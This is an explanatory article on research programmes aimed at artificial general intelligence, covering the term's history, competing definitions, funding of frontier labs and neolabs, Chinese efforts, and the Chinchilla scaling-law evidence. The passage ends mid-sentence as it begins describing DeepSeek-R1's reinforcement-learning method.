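# Research programmes aimed at artificial general intelligence

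## What is artificial general intelligence, and how did it become a research goal?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches human competence across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Most researchers treat it as hypothetical, though some now dispute that. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by a research organisation that measures AI systems, gives a similar definition as the common one, but variants differ on how well a system must perform and which tasks count. AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which does one kind of thing. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists narrow systems that already beat every human at their speciality, including Deep Blue, which defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence.

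### From Dartmouth to DeepMind

Researchers pursued artificial general intelligence before it had that name. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a two-month summer workshop for ten people at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The workshop took place in 1956 and gave artificial intelligence its name. It was based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The term "AI" alone then meant a thinking machine.

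In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, Wang (2007) writes that the ambitious early projects all failed to achieve general intelligence. Many of them were built on hand-written symbols and rules. Mainstream researchers turned to special-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original problem had proved so hard. Wang thinks this caused an identity crisis, leaving the field as a set of loosely related subfields with no common foundation. He builds a general-purpose system himself, so he has a stake in that judgement, but the change of direction is not in dispute.

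The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed technology for building things molecule by molecule. Gubrud (1997) argued that people, more than materials or machines, had always limited how fast a country could arm, because they tire, make mistakes and balk at pointless wars. A machine that could replace a human brain would remove that limit, and a factory could make copies without twenty years of schooling for each. It did not matter to Gubrud whether such a machine was conscious or resembled a brain, as long as it could do the work.

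Gubrud's phrase went largely unnoticed, and the term spread from a book title instead. In 2001 or 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were collecting chapters from people who still wanted to build general intelligence. Goertzel's working title was "Real AI", but he dropped it because narrow AI is real AI too, as he recalled in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He emailed friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel objects that it makes every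 existing system "weak", and that philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. He also has doubts about "artificial general intelligence", since no real intelligence is totally general.

In *Artificial general intelligence* (2007; accounts of its publication date range from 2005 to 2007), Goertzel and Pennachin claimed to be naming a body of work that had kept a low profile. They said it differed from ordinary AI in trying to engineer general intelligence "in the short term". About 40 researchers came to a workshop in 2006. By Wang's account, they started their own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009 because mainstream AI researchers did not share their outlook, and they also founded a society. They agreed that intelligence was worth studying as a whole, but on little else. Some wanted to copy the structure of the brain, others wanted to copy its outward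 behaviour, and a third group looked for a mathematical principle of rational action that did not depend on biology.

Legg took the idea into business in 2010, when he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. That August, Hassabis gave a talk in San Francisco on approaches to building AGI. A magazine article, later reposted by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, described him hesitating just before he said "AGI", as though he had only then noticed what he was admitting to. OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founding mission, according to Goldman's *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (2024), was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to trying to build AGI directly, but said it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else do so.

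### The machinery in plain words

Both companies built their best-known systems from neural networks, and most groups that now pursue AGI do the same. A neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps. Each step multiplies some numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The result becomes an input to later steps. The weights are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them.

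A training program finds those values automatically. It starts with random parameters, runs an example through the network and measures how far off the answer is. It then works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes all those changes at once and goes on to the next example.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text. Developers split a huge body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the error is about 1.39. Adjusting the network to raise that probability to 0.5 reduces the error to about 0.69. Developers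 repeat this over trillions of tokens in a phase called pretraining. This produces a model that continues text, and further training on instructions and good responses turns it into an assistant.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial, error and reward. The system acts, a scoring rule grades the outcome, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. Automatic grading is easy for a board game, which can be scored by who wins, or for software, which can be scored by whether it passes its tests, but much harder for good judgement in a negotiation.

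An agent is a system that acts in steps towards a goal. Usually, a trained model runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or clicking a button, and other software carries it out and returns the result. The model then chooses again, until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. The surrounding software, with its tools, memory and instructions, is called the harness.

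All of this takes compute, the amount of calculation used to train, test or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Most of these operations run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many of them in parallel. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train GPT-6 Astra, in its largest training run up to then.

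A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. If the questions or their solutions were in a system's training data, a high score may be partly recall, which is why Burnell and colleagues want tests that developers have never seen.

### Three definitions, one system

Gubrud, Goertzel and Pennachin, and OpenAI each defined AGI in ordinary words, and each had a different purpose in mind.

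| Definition | What the system must do | How much is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and do industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind | Usable in essentially any phase of that work |
| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | Understand and control itself, solve complex problems of many kinds, and learn to solve ones unknown when it was built | "A reasonable degree" of self-understanding and self-control; no comparison with humans |
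| OpenAI, 2018 | Work with a high degree of autonomy | Better than humans at most economically valuable work |

These three definitions differ in more than wording, as the claims about GPT-6 Astra show. When OpenAI launched the model on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, then announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, which grew out of the AGI conferences, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition or a test.

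The case that GPT-6 Astra is AGI is weak under OpenAI's own definition, which requires outperforming people at most paid work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports the company's figures: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer; 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests workflows of many steps. These are gains in autonomy, but they are hard to reconcile with that definition. Benchmark scores also can't settle the matter, which would require comparing Astra with working people across much of the economy.

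Astra looks better when judged by its ability to learn, which is what mattered to Goertzel and Pennachin. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, puts an agent into an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, and the agent has to work out both the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of these environments. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% with the standard harness, which does not. Even the lower score means that it solved many problems nobody had prepared it for. Whether it "learned" in the full sense is less clear. In Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Hassabis counts continual learning among the things still missing, because present models do not automatically update their underlying knowledge after a new experience. A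 person who works out a game still has the skill the next day. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI because closed and deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-endedness of the real world.

Gubrud's definition gives a third result. It requires a machine to be useful, but not to do the job better than a person. Astra is already usable for a good deal of skilled desk work. OpenAI says that it can lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. But Gubrud meant essentially *any* phase of industry or war, and his examples included running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. Success with office software is little evidence that Astra could do these things. The definition METR adopts for its own purposes, the automation of the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, avoids the difficulty with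 mines and aeroplanes, but it also covers complex projects lasting months.

So one model, on one set of results, falls short on paid work, comes fairly close on learning (depending on what "learn" means) and is mostly untested on industry. Wang concludes that announcements of AGI are only personal opinions, since researchers have no agreed definition. That seems right about Brockman's remark, but it goes too far as a general rule, because other people can check a claim that comes with a definition.

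The wording of the definition has also mattered financially. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, and "most economically valuable work" is a poor test to use in a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the attempts to fix the clause. According to press reports from December 2024, the two companies had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they made the payments between them independent of technological progress, which Willison reads as the end of the clause. Researchers have since tried to improve on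 these definitions with numerical ones, which score a system against samples of people.

### What counts as a research programme

A company can want AGI without having a research programme for it. Wang describes an AGI project as a theory of intelligence, a model that expresses the theory in symbols or mathematics, and a computer implementation of the model. This list is useful, but it omits the result that would show the theory to be wrong. Outsiders can judge a programme only if it has an aim, a hypothesis, a method and a test. The aim is what the group says it will build and whose definition of AGI it uses. The hypothesis is a claim about what general intelligence requires and present systems lack. The method is what the researchers actually build and train. The test is an experiment or measurement that could count against the hypothesis as well as for it.

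It helps to separate the hypothesis from the method, because a system can set a record for reasons unrelated to its designers' theory, and a system built on a sound theory may not work yet.

OpenAI, for example, aims to build AGI in the economic sense of its charter. Its working hypothesis seems to be that larger networks trained with more compute become more general, since it described its 2023 model GPT-4 as a milestone in scaling up deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). Its method is to carry out ever larger training runs and then add reinforcement learning. Its tests include benchmarks of computer use, office work and unfamiliar puzzles, on which Astra has so far scored between 41.4% and 99.9%.

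## Who is trying to build it, and who pays?

Venture-capital firms, chip makers and large technology companies pay for most AGI research today, and most of their money goes to a few companies. As recently as 2020, the field consisted largely of small companies and university groups, many of them built around one researcher's design.

### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

The fullest record of that period comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank. Earlier surveys had compared a few notable designs, but Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to list every active project and found 45. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the search in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

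They read the field's journal and conference proceedings, searched Google and Google Scholar, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. They also searched Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, neither of which Baum had searched. They counted a project as active if it had shown any public activity in the previous three years, even a blog post. For each project, they recorded the type of institution, the countries involved, the size, the stated goal, any military connections, whether the code was open, and how far the project engaged with AGI safety.

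The count rose from 45 to 72 projects mostly because the search improved. Of the 39 projects new to the list, 24 had already been active in 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues' corrected version of the earlier list has 70 projects.

| | Baum's list for 2017 | Corrected list for 2017 | List for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| Wholly or partly in private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
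| Wholly or partly in universities | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Wholly or partly in government | 4 | 4 | 3 |

So the real change over three years was small. Thirteen projects stopped and 15 started. The balance moved from universities towards companies, partly because several academic leaders had retired or moved to other AI work.

American groups led 32 of the 72 projects and Chinese groups led five. Nine projects had identifiable military connections, mostly grants for basic research. Eighteen had dedicated safety work. Four projects counted as large, which meant only about 50 or more full-time staff: OpenAI, DeepMind and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no sign in public sources that any government was pursuing AGI for strategic advantage.

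### Frontier developers

Investors have since put far more money into large language models than into any other approach on that list. Radical Ventures, a venture-capital firm, estimates that the frontier developers have raised nearly $400 billion in total. OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, raised $5.3 billion between them in the seven years from OpenAI's founding to the release of ChatGPT.

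Large technology companies fund or own the leading developers. Microsoft backs OpenAI, Amazon backs Anthropic, and Google has owned DeepMind since 2014. tportal's *Nvidia uložila u startup Mire Murati, morat će kupovati čipove od njih* reports that Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which also buy its chips. Customers pay a growing share, since OpenAI and Anthropic now take in tens of billions of dollars a year.

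OpenAI and DeepMind both set out to build AGI. Anthropic's founders shared OpenAI's confidence in larger models and were more outspoken about safety. Compute, such as the 100,000 or more GPUs used for GPT-6 Astra, is a better guide to the size of these companies than staff numbers.

### Neolabs

A neolab is a research-led start-up, usually founded by former staff of a frontier developer, that pursues a long-term technical bet before developing a product. By Radical's count, DeepMind has produced more than 40 neolab founders, more than the other frontier developers combined. Among neolabs, AMI Labs and World Labs work on models of the physical world, Ineffable Intelligence on learning from experience, and Recursive Superintelligence on AI that improves itself.

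Neolabs tend to have few people and a lot of money. Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, describes one that raised $1 billion in nine months, at a valuation of $6 billion, without a product. By headcount alone, GCRI would have classed it as a medium-sized project. Discovery Loop, the new company of former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean, had hired 43 people when it raised $1.2 billion, according to press headlines collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

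Estimates of the number of neolabs differ widely. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist. 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) cites one by Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, and Ámbito's *Neolabs* cites one by VC Cafe, which Ámbito describes as an Israeli investment fund.

| Who counted | Scope | Neolabs | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
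| The Economist | Labs founded over two years | 29 | $23 billion |
| Radical Ventures | Money raised over three years | Over 40 | $40 billion |
| Leonis Capital | Money raised since 2024; includes robotics and AI for science | 119 | $94.3 billion |
| VC Cafe | Latest large disclosed rounds only | 10 | $11.6 billion |

The average is between $0.8 billion and $1.2 billion per lab in all four rows, so the totals differ mainly because the sources count different numbers of companies. The Economist covers a period one year shorter than Radical's and counts only labs founded in that period. Radical also uses "neolab" loosely, for any start-up focused on long-term technical breakthroughs. It attributes only $15 billion to neolabs that pursue general intelligence, which suggests that more than half of its $40 billion went to labs with narrower aims. The $15 billion is probably the best figure for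 AGI research specifically, though it may leave out the latest deals.

Radical invests in such companies, including World Labs, and led Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion round. Its article ends by inviting neolab founders to get in touch. A venture firm gains if other investors think a new era has begun, so there is reason to be skeptical of Radical's enthusiasm, but its count is not obviously inflated. Leonis, admittedly another venture firm, used a wider definition and found nearly three times as many labs.

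According to The Economist, fewer than 35% of these labs had released anything commercial, and only slightly more than half had published code.

### Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. The company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", which is a more ambitious aim than AGI. By January 2026 it had raised $3 billion, most recently at a valuation of $32 billion, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. In July Nvidia invested a further, undisclosed sum. Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture* cites a Bloomberg report that it was $5 billion. If so, SSI may account for about a third of the money in The Economist's count.

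SSI sells nothing and has published no roadmap. It has told outsiders its aim but very little about its hypothesis, method or tests. Sutskever told an interviewer in November 2025 that he had some promising ideas he wanted to investigate, but he did not promise that they would lead anywhere. Nvidia said that it invested after getting unusual access to SSI's "closely guarded" research. Nvidia has people who can judge that research, so its investment is some evidence that the work is serious, but it also makes the computers that SSI needs.

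Thinking Machines Lab has shown a little more. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 and raised $2 billion five months later, at a valuation of $12 billion. She wants to build AI that is generally capable and easier for people to understand and adapt. "Generally capable" could mean AGI or something well short of it. The lab's first product, Tinker, came out in October 2025 and helps researchers fine-tune existing open models, which means training them further for a particular job. Its success or failure would not be evidence for or against any theory of general intelligence.

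Several co-founders have since left for Meta or returned to OpenAI. *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) reported in November that a third of the team had gone. The departures do not seem to have deterred investors. The company was then preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of up to $40 billion, and *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) had already reported that Nvidia would provide about half of a round of that size.

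The former DeepMind researchers Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded Reflection AI in 2024. The company raised $2 billion in October 2025 at a valuation of $8 billion and has held talks about a round at $25 billion. A year after the 2025 round, it unveiled Beam, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its parameters. Reuters' *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models* reports that Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion at a time, which makes it faster and cheaper to run.

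Reflection says that Beam reasons about as well as GLM-5.2, the flagship open model of the Chinese company Z.ai. If that holds up, Beam is better than any other American open-weight model and slightly behind the best Chinese ones, according to The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America’s Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*. Radical lists Reflection among the labs that believe language models only recombine what people already know, and that real discovery needs agents that learn from feedback. But Reflection built Beam to help business customers with coding and office tasks, so comparing it with GLM-5.2 shows whether Reflection can compete and provides little evidence for or against that hypothesis.

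### Why money is not enough

All three labs have had to secure compute as well as cash. Thinking Machines has agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup* reports that, according to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build. All the money in The Economist's count would pay for less than half of that, so a neolab usually has to rent. Reflection, for example, has billion-dollar agreements with SpaceX, which runs the Colossus 2 data centre, and with the cloud company Nebius, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026).

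Radical estimates that a typical neolab spends well over half its money on compute, and the firm thinks that guaranteed capacity over several years is now scarcer than capital. A lab that rents its compute may have to wait even with a billion dollars in the bank, because larger customers have already reserved the chips and electricity, and a better-connected rival with less money can overtake it.

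The wait also delays the science. A method that works in a small network may not work in a large one, and the only way to find out is to train the large one. Sutskever gave this as his reason for the Nvidia deal, saying SSI had research "worthy of scaling up" and needed a big computer to do it. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects to have ten times its present compute within 12 months.

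It also explains why Nvidia appears in so many of these deals. Radical ranks the company as the most active strategic investor in AI model developers, ahead of every venture firm, and much of its investment is likely to come back as orders for its chips. A high valuation may therefore reflect a chip maker's sales strategy or a lab's access to hardware, as well as investors' opinions of the research.

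The neolab Flapping Airplanes hopes to get round the problem by finding ways to train models on much less data and compute. If it succeeds, other small labs could use the same methods. Even so, it has raised $1 billion, some of it from Nvidia.

### Academic and open-source projects

University groups work with far less. In 2020 most projects on GCRI's list, academic or not, were small or medium-sized, and a medium-sized project had about 15 to 30 full-time people. The academic ones often relied on grants, several of them from American military research agencies such as DARPA. The European Union paid for the Human Brain Project, which had partners in 19 countries. Twelve of the 15 academic projects said they wanted to advance knowledge, and 11 published their code. The academic projects included NARS, Pei Wang's system at Temple University in Philadelphia. Outside the universities, Ben Goertzel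 led the open-source project OpenCog, and a few volunteers worked through GitHub without an institution.

Universities now have trouble keeping potential AGI researchers. Ben Spector, who leads Flapping Airplanes, took leave from his doctorate at Stanford in September 2025. By January 2026 the lab had $180 million in funding, and the $1 billion round followed within the year. Mint reports that a recruiting frenzy set off by neolabs is drawing promising students away from academia. The most capable open-source models now come from companies too. A university group can study Beam or GLM-5.2 in detail but would struggle to pay to train a model that size.

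### State-backed institutes and China

China is the clearest case of a government that explicitly funds general AI. Its State Council made general AI a goal in its 2017 "New Generation AI Development Plan", and in 2020 the country gained a dedicated institute, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, point out that the usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, puts "general" before "artificial intelligence". It means AI with broad uses, which may or may not match human abilities, so an official who calls for it does not necessarily mean human-level AGI.

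The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studied papers published between 2018 and 2022 to see what Chinese scientists were working on. Its researchers searched academic databases in Chinese and English for a dozen topics on which they thought general AI might depend, such as memory, reasoning, robotics and brain-inspired design. Experts picked out the relevant papers, and the researchers used those papers' authors, laboratories and funding codes to find more. After they removed thousands of papers on routine applications such as self-driving cars, 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors remained.

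CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine, and that the work is concentrated in Beijing. Peking University appeared on 153 papers, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation on 152, Tsinghua University on 139, the academy's university on 104 and BIGAI on 39. CSET puts these five institutions' share of the total at 70%, but it reached that figure by adding their paper counts together to get 587. This counts a paper twice if it has authors at two of the institutions, so the true share must be lower if they wrote any papers together.

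The broader conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. The experts chose papers on topics they considered precursors to AGI, and only 61 of the 850 discuss AGI as a goal in its own right. A similar search of American or British papers would surely turn up hundreds as well, but CSET didn't make that comparison. The study shows that many Chinese scientists work on relevant problems, but it can't show how many of them are trying to build AGI or how close they are. CSET also paid little attention to large language models, which China's best-known AI companies rely on, though it concedes that modelling human cognition may not be the quickest route to AGI.

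In October 2022, BIGAI became the host of China's only National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence. BIGAI's director, Zhu Songchun, had run a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 18 years. Beijing's municipal government announced an innovation park for general AI in the same district as BIGAI.

The large sums of 2026 are going to companies. In October, DeepSeek was close to raising at least 80 billion yuan ($12 billion), and its rival Moonshot had closed a round that valued it at $50 billion, according to Bloomberg reports relayed by The Daily Upside. China also has its own neolabs. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, left in March 2026 and registered a company in May. By August the company was worth about $2 billion and had no product, according to 虎嗅网's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026). The venture firms Gaorong and Sequoia China had each invested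 $100 million, and the internet company Tencent had invested $20 million.

Elsewhere, governments that support AI developers mostly want a national supplier. France has helped Mistral raise billions, and Radical, which owns part of the Canadian company Cohere, writes that fear of dependence on foreign technology has opened "vast pools" of sovereign wealth and strategic capital. The US government treats Reflection similarly. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has contracts with several federal agencies, and in March 2026 the US government brokered an agreement for Reflection to help South Korea build its own AI. None of this funding is explicitly for AGI, although some of it may pay for the same research.

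### The trouble with counting by stated aim

GCRI and CSET both had to decide which groups to list, and any rule based on stated goals will include some that don't belong, because anyone can put "AGI" on a website. Fitzgerald and colleagues found so many projects that claimed the goal but showed little other sign of pursuing it that they moved those projects to an appendix. Their three-year rule also kept disbanded groups on the list, and they counted a lone programmer on GitHub the same as OpenAI.

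The same rule leaves out important groups, including some that work in secret. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence at the time, and Fitzgerald and colleagues guessed that about as many were hidden in 2020. GCRI also excluded deep-learning groups unless they said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to survey. The list of 72 therefore has no entry for Google Brain, whose researchers helped invent the transformer, the network design on which OpenAI built its GPT models.

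Nor are stated aims always candid. Forty-five of the 72 projects belonged to profit-making companies, and three gave profit as a goal.

Today's neolabs would be just as hard to sort. Thinking Machines and Reflection might not make the list, because neither clearly says it is building AGI. SSI, which has $8 billion, states its aim more plainly than almost anyone, but it has shown so little of its work that a strict reader of GCRI's rules could put it in the appendix.

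## How does the scaling approach work, and what is the evidence for it?

The scaling hypothesis is that a neural network keeps becoming more generally capable as developers give it more parameters, training data and compute. In a stronger version, this growth continues to AGI without any fundamentally new idea. Most of the direct evidence concerns the weaker version, and the earliest comes from measurements of how well models predict text.

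### The Chinchilla formula

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows. They advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the text. By 2022 the largest models had hundreds of billions of parameters, and most were trained on only about 300 billion tokens of text.

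Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models had read far too little. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

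*L* is the loss, the error −ln *p* averaged over all tokens. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human writing is not fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from using a finite network, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text. The fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, α = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

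Training a network with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6*ND* FLOP. For each token, the network uses roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a larger network and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They thought Kaplan's team had got a different answer partly because it used the same training schedule for every run, which made the shorter runs perform worse than they could have.

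DeepMind tested this prediction by training Chinchilla, which used about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher. This is good evidence because Chinchilla was over four times the size of any model used in the fit, and the prediction could easily have failed.

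Putting Chinchilla's numbers into the formula gives a loss of 1.94. If a developer had ten times the compute and split the increase evenly, parameters and tokens would each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The new model would have 221 billion parameters, be trained on 4.4 trillion tokens and have a predicted loss of 1.86.

### Later estimates of the constants

The constants in that example are now mostly of historical interest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it from a figure in the 2022 paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The published formula fitted these 240 points badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. These problems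 arose because the fitting program had stopped too early, as DeepMind's researchers confirmed, and because the paper had rounded the results too coarsely.

| | Floor (E) | Loss from finite size | Loss from finite data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original constants, Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Original constants, ten times the compute | 1.69 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| Re-estimated constants, Chinchilla | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
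| Re-estimated constants, ten times the compute | 1.82 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.92 |

The new constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, as did the other two methods in the 2022 paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) also found that the reported model sizes differed by up to 15.2% from the sizes implied by the models' designs, but correcting for this barely changed the ratio. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula on a different collection of web text and, for Gopher's compute budget, got an optimum of 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens, which almost exactly matches Chinchilla.

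Developers now deliberately exceed the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that a company also pays every time somebody uses the model. A smaller model trained on much more text costs more to train than one that reaches the same loss at the 20-to-1 ratio, but it is cheaper to run.

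The formula is much less reliable for long-range forecasts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original data well but predicts worse as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the target grows. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fitted each set at least as well as the standard method's choice. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the set, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they implied for the same loss. So a company can use a scaling law to plan its next training run, but not to calculate how much compute AGI would take, even if it knew what loss AGI required.

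### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Using ten times the compute lowered the loss from 1.94 to 1.86, a drop of less than 4%. That percentage understates the improvement because most of the loss is the floor, which no amount of training can remove. The removable part fell by 29%, from 0.247 to 0.175. The loss is also an average per token, so improvements compound over a passage. On average, the larger model assigns a 100-token paragraph more than 1,300 times the probability that the smaller one does.

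Small gains in accuracy can also let a model complete much longer tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing *t* steps is *p*^*t*. It therefore has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show up on an ordinary test, lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

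Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, but acknowledge that it is simplified, since real models can correct themselves and their accuracy changes as they go. So they also ran an experiment in which they gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, but the larger ones stayed correct for many more turns. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and even the best one's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. One reason was that models became more likely to make mistakes once the conversation contained their own earlier ones, and increasing model size did not fix this.

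Scaling up a model does not guarantee that a particular ability will improve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and fell, got worse or showed no clear pattern. Some of this irregularity comes from how researchers measure performance. On one set of yes-or-no questions, for example, a trend appeared only when the comparison included models with a wider range of losses.

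Training data also affects how well loss predicts capability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability, even across different network designs, if the models were trained on the same data. The correspondence can fail when the data differs. Lourie and colleagues found cases where changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training dataset looked better. So the evidence that larger models are more capable overall is strong, but predictions about any one skill are unreliable.

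### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text in the way people would, whether or not what they wrote was true. Developers now add a long phase of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning practice on problems whose answers a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published a detailed account of the method. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started with a model that had only been through pretraining and repeated the following steps:

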